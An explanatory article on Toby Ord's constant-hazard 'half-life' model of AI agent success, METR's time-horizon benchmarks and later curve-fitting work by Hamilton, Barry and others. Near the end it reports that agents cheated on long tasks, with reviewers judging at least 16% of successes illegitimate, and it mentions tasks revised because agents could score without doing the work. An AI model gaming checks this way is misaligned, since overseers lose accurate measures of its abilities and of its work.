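# Toby Ord's half-life model of AI agent success rates

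## How METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete

AI agents are AI models run with tools in a loop to carry out tasks over many steps, and they succeed less often as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would need. A single number, the agent's half-life, would then describe how its success rate falls with task length. The half-life is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If Ord is right, anyone who knows it can calculate how long a task the agent could do with 80% or 99% reliability, which most people who want to use an agent need to know.

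Ord based his model on existing data from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Two months before Ord's essay, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tried to put GPT-2 from 2019 and the models of 2025 on a single scale. It graded each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Existing benchmarks didn't provide such a scale because models max out each one within a few years, and a score on one is a poor guide to a score on the next.

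### The tasks and the human clock

METR put together 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, known as SWAA, are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them because models as old as GPT-3 fail everything longer than a minute. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that run from a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended problems in machine learning research, all rated at eight hours. Some examples give a feel for the range:

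| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom graphics-chip code |

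To get the human times, METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, and professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted the longer ones, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times. There were more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves. The human participants in RE-Bench were trying for the best score they could get, with no set point at which a task was complete, so METR fixed the time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours.

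Skilled people can take very different amounts of time on the same task. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. METR's task times resemble the contractors'. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its current figures, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project.

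Human time measures the size of a task, not how long the agent runs. A two-hour task is one that takes a person about two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several drafts. The "minute" in Ord's failure rate per minute is also a minute of human work, however long the agent takes.

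### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, with the same resources as the human participants. METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but on the others partial progress earns no credit, which matters most on long tasks such as those in RE-Bench. METR also gave less weight to tasks with many near-copies in the collection, such as the crossword puzzles.

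The time humans take to complete a task predicts fairly well how often agents succeed at it. The success rate, averaged over all the models, falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. The R² is about 0.83, so task length accounts for most of the variation in average success between tasks.

For each agent separately, METR fits a curve through the passes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

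success = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b)

where t is the human time of the task. The fit chooses the other two numbers to suit the agent. T50 is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half: put t = T50 into the formula and the answer is 1/2 whatever b may be. The exponent b sets how sharply success falls on either side of that point. It is easiest to see in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the formula makes the odds equal to (T50/t)^b. When b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. When b is 2, doubling the length cuts them to a quarter. A very large b would give something like a cliff, with near-certain success below T50 and near-certain failure above it.

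The 80% time horizon, T80, is calculated from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so T80 is T50 divided by 4^(1/b). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 Anthropic model and the best in the study, Kwa and colleagues found a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of about 15 minutes. The ratio is almost exactly four, so b for that agent is very close to 1. On this curve, its chance of success is one in three on a two-hour task and about 11% on an eight-hour one.

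METR describes its fitted curve as logistic, but Ord points out that it has the logistic S-shape only when human time is on a logarithmic scale, as in METR's charts. On an ordinary scale of minutes it is a log-logistic curve, which starts at 100% for a task of no length and falls off in a long tail. The fit is fairly good except at the one-minute mark, where success rates jump. SWAA ends and HCAST begins at that point, so the jump may come more from combining different collections of tasks than from anything about one-minute tasks.

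METR uses a 50% success rate because that horizon is the easiest to estimate reliably. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If the automatic scoring were broken on one task in fifty, for example, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%. A handful of bad tasks has little effect on the 50% horizon. But users need agents that succeed much more than half the time, and Ord's model is an attempt to estimate the horizons for higher success rates from the 50% horizon.

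### The trend METR reported

Kwa and colleagues estimated T50 for 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and plotted it against release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, which means T50 grew exponentially. It doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. T80 was much shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 213 days. Extending the T50 trend, they expected agents to reach a T50 of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

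The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for agents, so a batch that happens to suit AI raises every model's horizon together and barely changes the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, supports this. It allowed for the uncertainty in the human times, including the failed attempts that METR discards, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

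An error that affects short and long tasks differently is a bigger worry, because it distorts the trend itself. Kwa and colleagues probably found such an error when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repairs to open-source software. They got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute the difference to SWE-bench annotators underestimating how long the easiest tasks take. This would make weak models, which can only do easy tasks, look weaker than they are, so progress would look faster than it is.

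### Ord's puzzle and the language of survival

Ord asks what it means for an agent to be able to do an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when the longer task could be seen as just two 8-hour tasks in a row.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault. The second half of a 16-hour task may therefore be harder because it depends on everything in the first, which would partly explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord's explanation does not require the second half to be harder. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through each eight-hour half, it has only a 25% chance of completing the whole task.

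Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It was developed for patients and machine parts, and Ord's argument uses two of its ideas. A survival curve shows the share of the original group still going at each age. It starts at 100% and never rises. The hazard rate is the chance that something that has survived so far will fail in the next short period. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pumps break in their first year, and 45 of the remaining 900 break in their second. The survival curve drops from 100% to 90% and then to 85.5%, while the yearly hazard rate falls from 10% to 5%. Hazard rates can also rise with age: for people, the rate is high just after birth, falls through childhood and climbs again in later life.

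Ord reads an agent's success curve as a survival curve, with the time a task takes a human in place of age and a failed task in place of a death. A medical survival study follows the same patients from year to year, whereas METR's curve combines results from different tasks. Its figure at eight hours comes from attempts at eight-hour tasks and does not directly measure how agents do eight hours into a longer task. The pass-or-fail scores also don't record when in a task the agent went wrong. Ord therefore infers the hazard rate from how success varies between tasks.

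### The measurement today

The agents have since outgrown the original tasks. METR (2026) released a larger collection in January of that year, Time Horizon 1.1 or TH1.1, and the March 2025 version became TH1.0. The new one has 228 tasks. METR added 73, dropped 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or because agents could get the points without doing the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly moved, at 60 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With old models marked down and new ones marked up, recent growth looked faster:

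| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| T50 doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (TH1.0 figures for models before 2023) |
| Models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure, compared with 212 days in the original study, includes models released later in 2025. A weakness of TH1.1 that the table does not show is that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The other times are estimates.

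Even the larger collection, TH1.1, was adequate for only a few months. Finding where a curve crosses 50% requires a good number of tasks that the agent fails, and TH1.1 was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that model's figure as "at least 16 hours" and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks ran to 16 hours of human time.

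METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both tenfold gains look identical on METR's chart.

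METR's latest update, released on November 20, 2026, introduced a new task collection, TH2. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information and puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. He says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two recent rates from TH1.1, so it doesn't indicate a further speed-up, but it is still about twice as fast as the trend available to Ord. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes a little over two doublings, or between seven and eight months at the current rate. The one-month horizon would then arrive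 in 2027, at least a year before the range that Kwa and colleagues gave.

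## How a constant failure rate gives an agent a half-life

Ord's model treats a long task as a chain of steps, and failing at any step means failing the task. Suppose each step would take a person ten minutes, and the agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, regardless of how the earlier steps went. A 20-minute task has two steps, so the agent completes it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. An hour-long task has six steps, so the success rate falls to 53%. It is 28% for a two-hour task and 8% for a four-hour task. Every step is equally hard, so the success rate falls only because longer tasks give the agent more chances to fail.

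For a general formula, let each step take d minutes and let q be the chance of getting through it. A task of t minutes has t/d steps, so the chance of completing it is

S(t) = q^(t/d)

Nobody knows q or d for a real agent, but T50 can replace them both. By definition the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T50, so q^(T50/d) = 1/2. It follows that q^(1/d) = 2^(-1/T50), and raising both sides to the power t gives

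S(t) = 2^(-t/T50)

The success rate therefore halves each time the task length increases by T50. It is 50% at T50, 25% at twice that length and 12.5% at three times. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T50 as the half-life. The hazard rate is ln 2 divided by T50, or about 0.69/T50. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a T50 of 59 minutes, this is a 1.2% chance of failure per minute of human time.

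### Why the size of the steps doesn't matter

The formula gives the same chance of success however a task is divided, so it also works for real tasks, whose steps vary in length. Ord's example is a 60-minute task that could be treated as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life, the chance of success is 88.9% on a 10-minute task, 79.1% on a 20-minute task and 98.83% on a 1-minute task. The first division gives 0.889^6 and the second gives 0.791 × 0.9883^40. Both are about 49%, the same as putting 60 minutes straight into the formula.

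The three answers agree because the chance of getting through a + b minutes of work is always the chance for a minutes times the chance for b minutes. Among curves that fall steadily from 100%, only the exponential has this property. The model makes the strong assumption that an agent's chance of success depends only on how long the work would take a human, so ten minutes of one kind of work is exactly as risky as ten minutes of any other.

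A constant failure rate makes the model "memoryless", meaning the chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how much the agent has already done. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 12.5% chance of finishing a three-hour task. If it gets through the first two hours' worth of work without a fatal mistake, its chance of finishing is 50%, the same as for a new one-hour task. Ord notes that this would be surprising in an agent that reasons. One might expect it to improve as it gets to know a project, or to get worse as old output piles up and it loses track of instructions.

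### Monday's work and Tuesday's work

Ord applies the same multiplication to two days of work. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at Monday's work has a 25% chance of succeeding at both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model treats the steps of a task as independent only in a narrow sense, so it is compatible with METR's rule that the parts of a long task must depend on each other. For example, an agent might spend Tuesday extending a program it wrote on Monday. Tuesday's work can depend entirely on Monday's, as long as the chance of getting through Tuesday, if Monday's work was sound, is the same as for any other day's work.

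The 25% figure makes more sense for coherent tasks than for separable ones. Given METR's example of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, an agent with a half-life of one hour would have a 1 in 2^1000 chance of getting them all right, which is effectively zero. But it would get about 500 right, and those answers are useful even if the rest are wrong. In a coherent task that runs over Monday and Tuesday, a mistake on Monday can make Tuesday's work worthless too.

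Checking the work partway through can make a long task much more achievable. An agent with a half-life of one working day succeeds at a ten-day task once in 1,024 attempts on average. If someone could check each day's worth of work and have the agent redo any that went wrong, each day's worth would take two attempts on average, and the whole task would take about 20 days' worth of work. This requires recognising bad work at the time, which may be difficult in METR's typical long task, debugging a complex system.

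### From one horizon to all the others

If the curve is exponential, one time horizon is enough to calculate the rest. Write Tp for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p. Setting S(Tp) = p and taking logarithms gives Tp = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5. The same goes for any other success rate q, and dividing one equation by the other leaves Ord's general rule:

Tp / Tq = ln p / ln q

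For the 80% horizon this is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. A rough check is that 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51, so three stretches of work at 80% each make one stretch at about 50%. Applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule gives:

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 59 minutes |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds |
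| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

One circulating copy of Ord's essay misprints the last ratio as 1/70. Each further "nine" of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter, because at high success rates the risk of failure is almost proportional to the length of the task. At a failure rate of 1.2% per minute, an agent's risk of failure reaches 1% in a little under a minute.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T80 at 15 minutes, a quarter of its T50. The exponential predicts about a third, or 19 minutes. Ord considers the two close enough, given how noisy the results are. This check is weaker than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off its fitted log-logistic curve, so it largely compares one curve with another. But the four-minute gap is small compared with METR's uncertainty about the model's T50, which had an interval of 28 to 94 minutes when METR listed its original estimates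 again in January 2026.

The two curves differ much more on long tasks. Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so a 90% chance becomes 81% after one doubling and 66% after two, while a 10% chance becomes 1% after one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model gives a 24% chance of success on a two-hour task, compared with 33% on METR's curve. On an eight-hour task, the model gives about 0.4%, compared with 11% on METR's curve.

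### Ord's evidence

METR's charts for six agents show success rates at different task lengths as bars, with the log-logistic curve on top. Ord drew an exponential curve over each chart. The exponential also looks S-shaped because the charts put the time tasks take humans on a logarithmic scale. It fit better than METR's curve for some agents and worse for others, and Ord judged it about as good overall.

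If the two curves fit equally well, the exponential has the advantage of being simpler. It has one adjustable parameter, while METR's curve has two, and a second parameter lets a curve fit noise in the data. Ord also considers the exponential much more likely before looking at any data, because it is the simplest survival curve. Kwa and colleagues had not compared their curve with alternatives, so there was no published result against the exponential.

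Ord judged the fit by eye, which is a weak test. He called the results "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal statistical comparison. METR's original collection also had few tasks of eight hours or more, where the curves differ most. In February 2026, after someone else had made such a comparison, Ord accepted that the hazard rate probably falls as a task goes on.

Even in 2025 Ord claimed only that something like a constant failure rate was "roughly true or stochastically true". Any curve other than an exponential would imply that the failure rate changes systematically during a task, and Ord didn't think the data justified assuming that. If later work found such a change, the exponential would still be a useful baseline, and an agent's departures from it might hint at what the agent was doing wrong or right. Ord also left open whether the pattern would hold outside METR's collection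 of tasks. A computer can score every task in that collection, agents don't have to deal with other agents, and limits on resources are loose. Elsewhere, the time people need for a task can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, but can quickly do rote mathematics that would take a person a very long time.

### Do agents recover from their mistakes?

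Ord took the exponential fit as indirect evidence about how agents fail. If a task consists of many steps in a row, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task, success should fall exponentially as tasks get longer. This would also mean that agents are bad at noticing and repairing earlier mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had similarly said, when they announced their results, that agents seem to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge that single steps require.

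The chain of steps is a plausible explanation, but the conclusion about recovery doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. An exponential curve gives only the rate of fatal mistakes, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages one per 85 minutes of human work. An agent could have that rate by making one mistake every 85 minutes and never recovering, or by making one every eight and a half minutes and repairing nine out of ten. If the chances of making and repairing a mistake stay constant throughout the task, both agents have the same exponential curve and half-life. Telling them apart requires a record of individual mistakes, which pass-or-fail scores don't provide.

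Comparing agents with people could help explain recovery. Ord noticed that human success rates in METR's data fall more slowly than an exponential, though there are other possible explanations.

### What the trend means if the hazard rate is constant

The constant-hazard model would explain why T50 and T80 have doubled at almost the same rate. Each horizon equals a fixed number divided by the hazard rate, so if the hazard rate halves, T50, T80 and T99 all double. Ord could therefore restate METR's trend by saying that an agent's chance of failing per minute of human time halves every seven months. On this view, agents can move from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks by making fatal mistakes half as often, without needing a new ability.

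The matching doubling times of T50 and T80 are not evidence for the constant-hazard model in particular, because any success curve produces them if it keeps its shape and only its scale grows. On METR's curve, the ratio of T80 to T50 depends only on the exponent b. If b is the same for old and new agents, the two horizons double at the same rate, whatever the value of b. The match does suggest that the shape of the curve hasn't changed much as agents have improved. If new agents had been getting more reliable on easy tasks faster than they were improving on hard ones, T80 would have grown faster than T50.

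Ord makes a stronger claim in the web version of his essay. He argues that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every point stretches the whole success curve by that factor, whatever the curve's shape, and that nothing else can lengthen all the horizons by the same factor. If he is right, METR's data would show a uniform fall in the hazard rate even if the rate isn't constant within a task.

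Halving the hazard rate doubles every time horizon only when the hazard rate is constant. Halving it at every point turns each success rate into its square root, which is not generally the same as stretching the curve to twice its length. On METR's curve with b = 1, which is close to the fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent has a 25% chance of success at three times T50. Halving its hazard rate throughout raises that 25% to 50%, so T50 triples, but T80 grows by a factor of only 2.25. To double every horizon on such a curve, the hazard rate would have to be half as high and also change half as fast over the course of the task. Equal doubling times therefore show a uniform halving of the hazard rate only if one already assumes that the rate is constant.

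### How long high reliability takes to arrive

The horizon ratios also give a forecast of how long agents will take to reach higher success rates on tasks of the same length. Suppose agents have just reached a T50 of one hour. Their T80 is then about 19 minutes and must grow 3.1-fold to reach an hour, which takes 1.6 doublings. Their T99 must grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the delay. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, Ord got rounded delays of one year for T80, two for T90, four for T99 and six for T99.9, with two more years for each further nine of reliability.

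Those delays have shrunk along with the doubling time. Faisal's figure for late 2026 was roughly 3.6 months, which cuts them nearly in half:

| Horizon | Doublings behind T50 | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| T80 | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| T90 | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| T99 | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| T99.9 | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

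Each extra nine of reliability now takes about a year instead of two. If the best agents of late 2026 have a T50 of about 40 hours, the model puts their T99 at about 35 minutes. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success on week-long tasks around September 2028.

In the model, each doubling of T50 replaces an agent's success rate on a given task with its square root, so an agent that starts at 25% goes to 50%, then 71%, 84% and 92%. Once success is high, each doubling roughly halves the failure rate. Those four doublings would take more than two years at the old pace and about 14 months at the new one.

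The delays depend on the doubling time and the ratios between horizons, so they don't require an accurate horizon for any one agent. This helps because METR's doubling times are more reliable than its horizons. ErnestScribbler identified a possible bias in the doubling times that the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

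The ratios are less certain, especially at high success rates. The T80 ratio can at least be compared with a measurement. METR found a fourfold gap between T50 and T80 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means a delay of two doublings instead of the model's 1.6, or about seven months at the current pace instead of six. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to T50 and T80, but that is a claim about how fast they grow and gives little evidence of how far behind they start. METR publishes no 99% horizons, so the 22-month delay for T99 comes entirely from the assumption that the curve is exponential.

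## Which curve fits, and what it means for highly reliable work

Ord's forecasts for highly reliable agents depend on the success curve being exponential, an assumption he had checked only by eye. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested it by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data. Within weeks, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

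### Letting the failure rate change

Hamilton used the Weibull curve, the next simplest curve in survival analysis after the exponential. Written in terms of T50, it is

S(t) = 2^(-(t/T50)^k)

This formula adds a shape parameter, k. When k is 1, the formula is Ord's exponential. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k-1), so it falls as t grows if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.6, it drops by 24% each time t doubles. If the curve describes what happens during a task, an agent two hours into the task is 24% less likely to fail in the next minute than it was after one hour.

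Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, though Ord describes the values as clustered around 0.6, and it was 0.37 for humans. Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Better models had curves of roughly the same shape, stretched over longer tasks.

That agrees with METR's finding that T50 and T80 double at about the same rate. Doubling every horizon requires halving the hazard rate under the constant-hazard model, but only cutting it by about a third at every point if k = 0.6.

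Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve. Each curve fitted better for seven AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Neither curve is simpler, since both have two parameters per agent.

The hazard rate also falls on both curves. On a log-logistic curve with b at or below 1, it falls from the start. METR's 2025 curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where b is close to 1, already implied that the hazard rate at 59 minutes was half its starting value. Nobody had pointed this out because METR was using the curve to find horizons rather than to study how agents fail.

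### What persuaded Ord, and what it changes

The exponential is a Weibull with k = 1, so the Weibull always fits at least as well. Ord therefore gave little weight to its better fit. He was convinced by the estimates of k, which were significantly below 1 for every model.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem from the number of models, because they all attempted the same tasks. If METR's collection contained some faulty short tasks and some long ones that suit AI, every agent's k would be estimated too low.

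If Ord's new view is right, agents do better than his original model predicts on tasks longer than T50 and worse on shorter ones. The table compares the three curves, using k = 0.6 and b = 0.8 because these values make the Weibull and the log-logistic almost equally steep at T50.

| Curve | Success at a tenth of T50 | Success at four times T50 | T80 as a share of T50 | T99 as a share of T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
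| Exponential | 93% | 6% | 0.32 | about 1/70 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 0.15 | about 1/1,160 |
| Log-logistic, b = 0.8 | 86% | 25% | 0.18 | about 1/310 |

The Weibull and the log-logistic give similar values except in the last column, where they differ because the risk of failure shrinks at different rates as tasks get very short. Under the exponential, a task must be ten times shorter for failure to be ten times rarer. Under the log-logistic it must be about 18 times shorter, and under the Weibull about 46 times shorter.

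For an agent with a T50 of 40 hours, T99 is 35 minutes under the exponential curve, about 8 minutes under the log-logistic and about 2 minutes under the Weibull. If horizons double every 3.6 months, T99 reaches a given task length 22 months after T50 does under the exponential, 30 months after under the log-logistic and 37 months after under the Weibull. The predicted date for 99% success on week-long tasks therefore moves from September 2028 under the exponential to around May 2029 under the log-logistic or December 2029 under the Weibull.

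Ord gives a Weibull T99 one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic T99. In the table it is a little over a quarter as long, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the exact values of k and b. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

More data of the kind METR collects won't soon settle which curve fits. Hamilton estimated that telling the two curves apart on very easy tasks could take more than 10,000 tasks, and TH1.1 has 228. Someone who needs 99% reliability on one kind of task is better off measuring it directly. If an agent passes 300 such tasks in a row, its failure rate on them is very probably below 1%.

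### People and long tasks

Ord had already noticed in 2025 that human success falls more slowly than an exponential as tasks get longer. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. He wrote that a constant hazard rate would then reduce success to 25% on three-hour tasks, 12.5% on six-hour tasks and 6.25% on twelve-hour tasks, but people were still above 20% at that point.

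The last two figures are wrong. Under Ord's rule, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the figures should be 6.25% at 6 hours and about 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord left them unchanged when he added a note about Hamilton's work to the web version in February 2026. Correcting them strengthens his point, because people's success rate at 12 hours is then about 50 times what a constant hazard rate would give, rather than about three times.

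Hamilton's curve for humans, with k = 0.37 and a T50 of an hour and a half, gives a 22% success rate on 12-hour tasks. An agent with the same T50 and a k of 0.6 would succeed 9% of the time. A low k is an advantage only on long tasks, since on one-minute tasks the human curve gives about 88% and the agent's about 95%.

One explanation is that people are better at catching and fixing their mistakes. But Ord pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same shape. Suppose half the people have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of six hours. Together they succeed at 48% of 90-minute tasks and 12.5% of 12-hour tasks. Each group's failure rate stays constant, but the overall curve flattens because almost everyone who succeeds at the longest tasks comes from the better group.

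Each agent has its own curve, so differences in ability between agents can't explain why their k is below 1. But differences in ability between people make it hard to interpret the comparison between 0.37 and 0.6. A fairer comparison would need a separate curve for each person, but METR typically has only about four human attempts at each task.

### One slope for every agent

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry compared METR's curve with 11 alternatives, including the Weibull, a log-logistic that never quite reaches 100%, and several methods that assume no particular formula. He removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to an agent's other results, and checked how well it predicted the missing ones. This helps prevent a flexible curve from scoring well just by fitting noise.

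A log-logistic curve with a separate T50 for each agent and one b shared by all agents gave the best predictions. Estimating b separately for each agent added noise that outweighed any benefit. The Weibull and most of the other log-logistic versions predicted almost as well.

This partly supports Ord's 2025 argument. He had preferred a curve with one parameter per agent, and the best-fitting curve has one per agent plus a slope that all agents share. But that slope is estimated from the data, whereas the exponential's shape is fixed in advance. Barry tested neither Ord's plain exponential nor the model that would be closest to it, a Weibull with the same k for every agent.

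Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026. The shared slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They then did even better on all 12 by keeping one number per agent and estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where METR's straight-line assumption fits worst.

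Their result is a problem for any fixed ratio between horizons, including Ord's. An agent whose T50 is just above 30 minutes may reach 80% success only on very short tasks, because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent with a T50 of many hours has no such flat stretch between its T50 and T80.

The choice of curve matters most for agents near the limit of METR's tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry found that reasonable choices changed T50 by a factor of about 1.5 and T80 by a factor of 2. A few failures on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect, because the log-logistic predicts almost certain success on very short tasks and the whole curve becomes shallower to fit the failures. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the agent's T80 nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record.

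### Checking the 80% horizon

The ratio of T80 to T50 gives a rough test of the exponential, which predicts 0.32 for every agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly close at 0.25, but later agents are mostly further away. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 137 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Metavert lists METR's figures for six newer models, as they stood in October 2026:

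| Agent | T50 (95% interval) | T80 (95% interval) | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 0.16 |
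| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 186 min (96–402 min) | 0.18 |

All six are below 0.32, and most are close to what the other two curves give. The intervals are too wide to tell from any single agent which curve fits best. For Mythos Preview, the exponential predicts a T80 of 5.6 hours, which is inside the measured interval, but the agent's T50 is beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. For Opus 4.6, the exponential predicts 3.9 hours, well above the top of the interval, but if the agent's true T50 were 5.3 hours, the prediction would be 1.7 hours.

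Some of the shortfall probably comes from errors in the human times. If a task recorded as 20 minutes really takes an hour, an agent that fails it looks unreliable on 20-minute tasks. When Barry tried to correct for such errors, the T50 of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes and its T80 rose to 76 minutes. That raises the ratio of T80 to T50 from 0.10 to 0.17, about half what the exponential predicts. Barry stressed that the correction is very uncertain.

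Cheating also distorts the measured success rates on long tasks. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. Removing those successes would make the curves steeper and bring them closer to the exponential. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a T50 of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

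The ratios also help with a puzzle Ord raised about Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures, a T50 of 4 hours 49 minutes and a T80 of 27 minutes. Ord had expected such a large gap to mean a k closer to the human value, but Hamilton's updated fit put the model's k in line with other agents. Ord suspected noise, which was reasonable because METR (2026) had given an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the T50.

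After METR's later revisions, the gap is no longer unusually large for a recent agent. A Weibull curve through the two original horizons has a k of about 0.48, between the human value and the typical agent's. With the newer T80 of 49 minutes, k is about 0.63. METR had since changed its task collection, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made every curve slightly too shallow and had generally lowered T80.

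### The cost of a successful attempt

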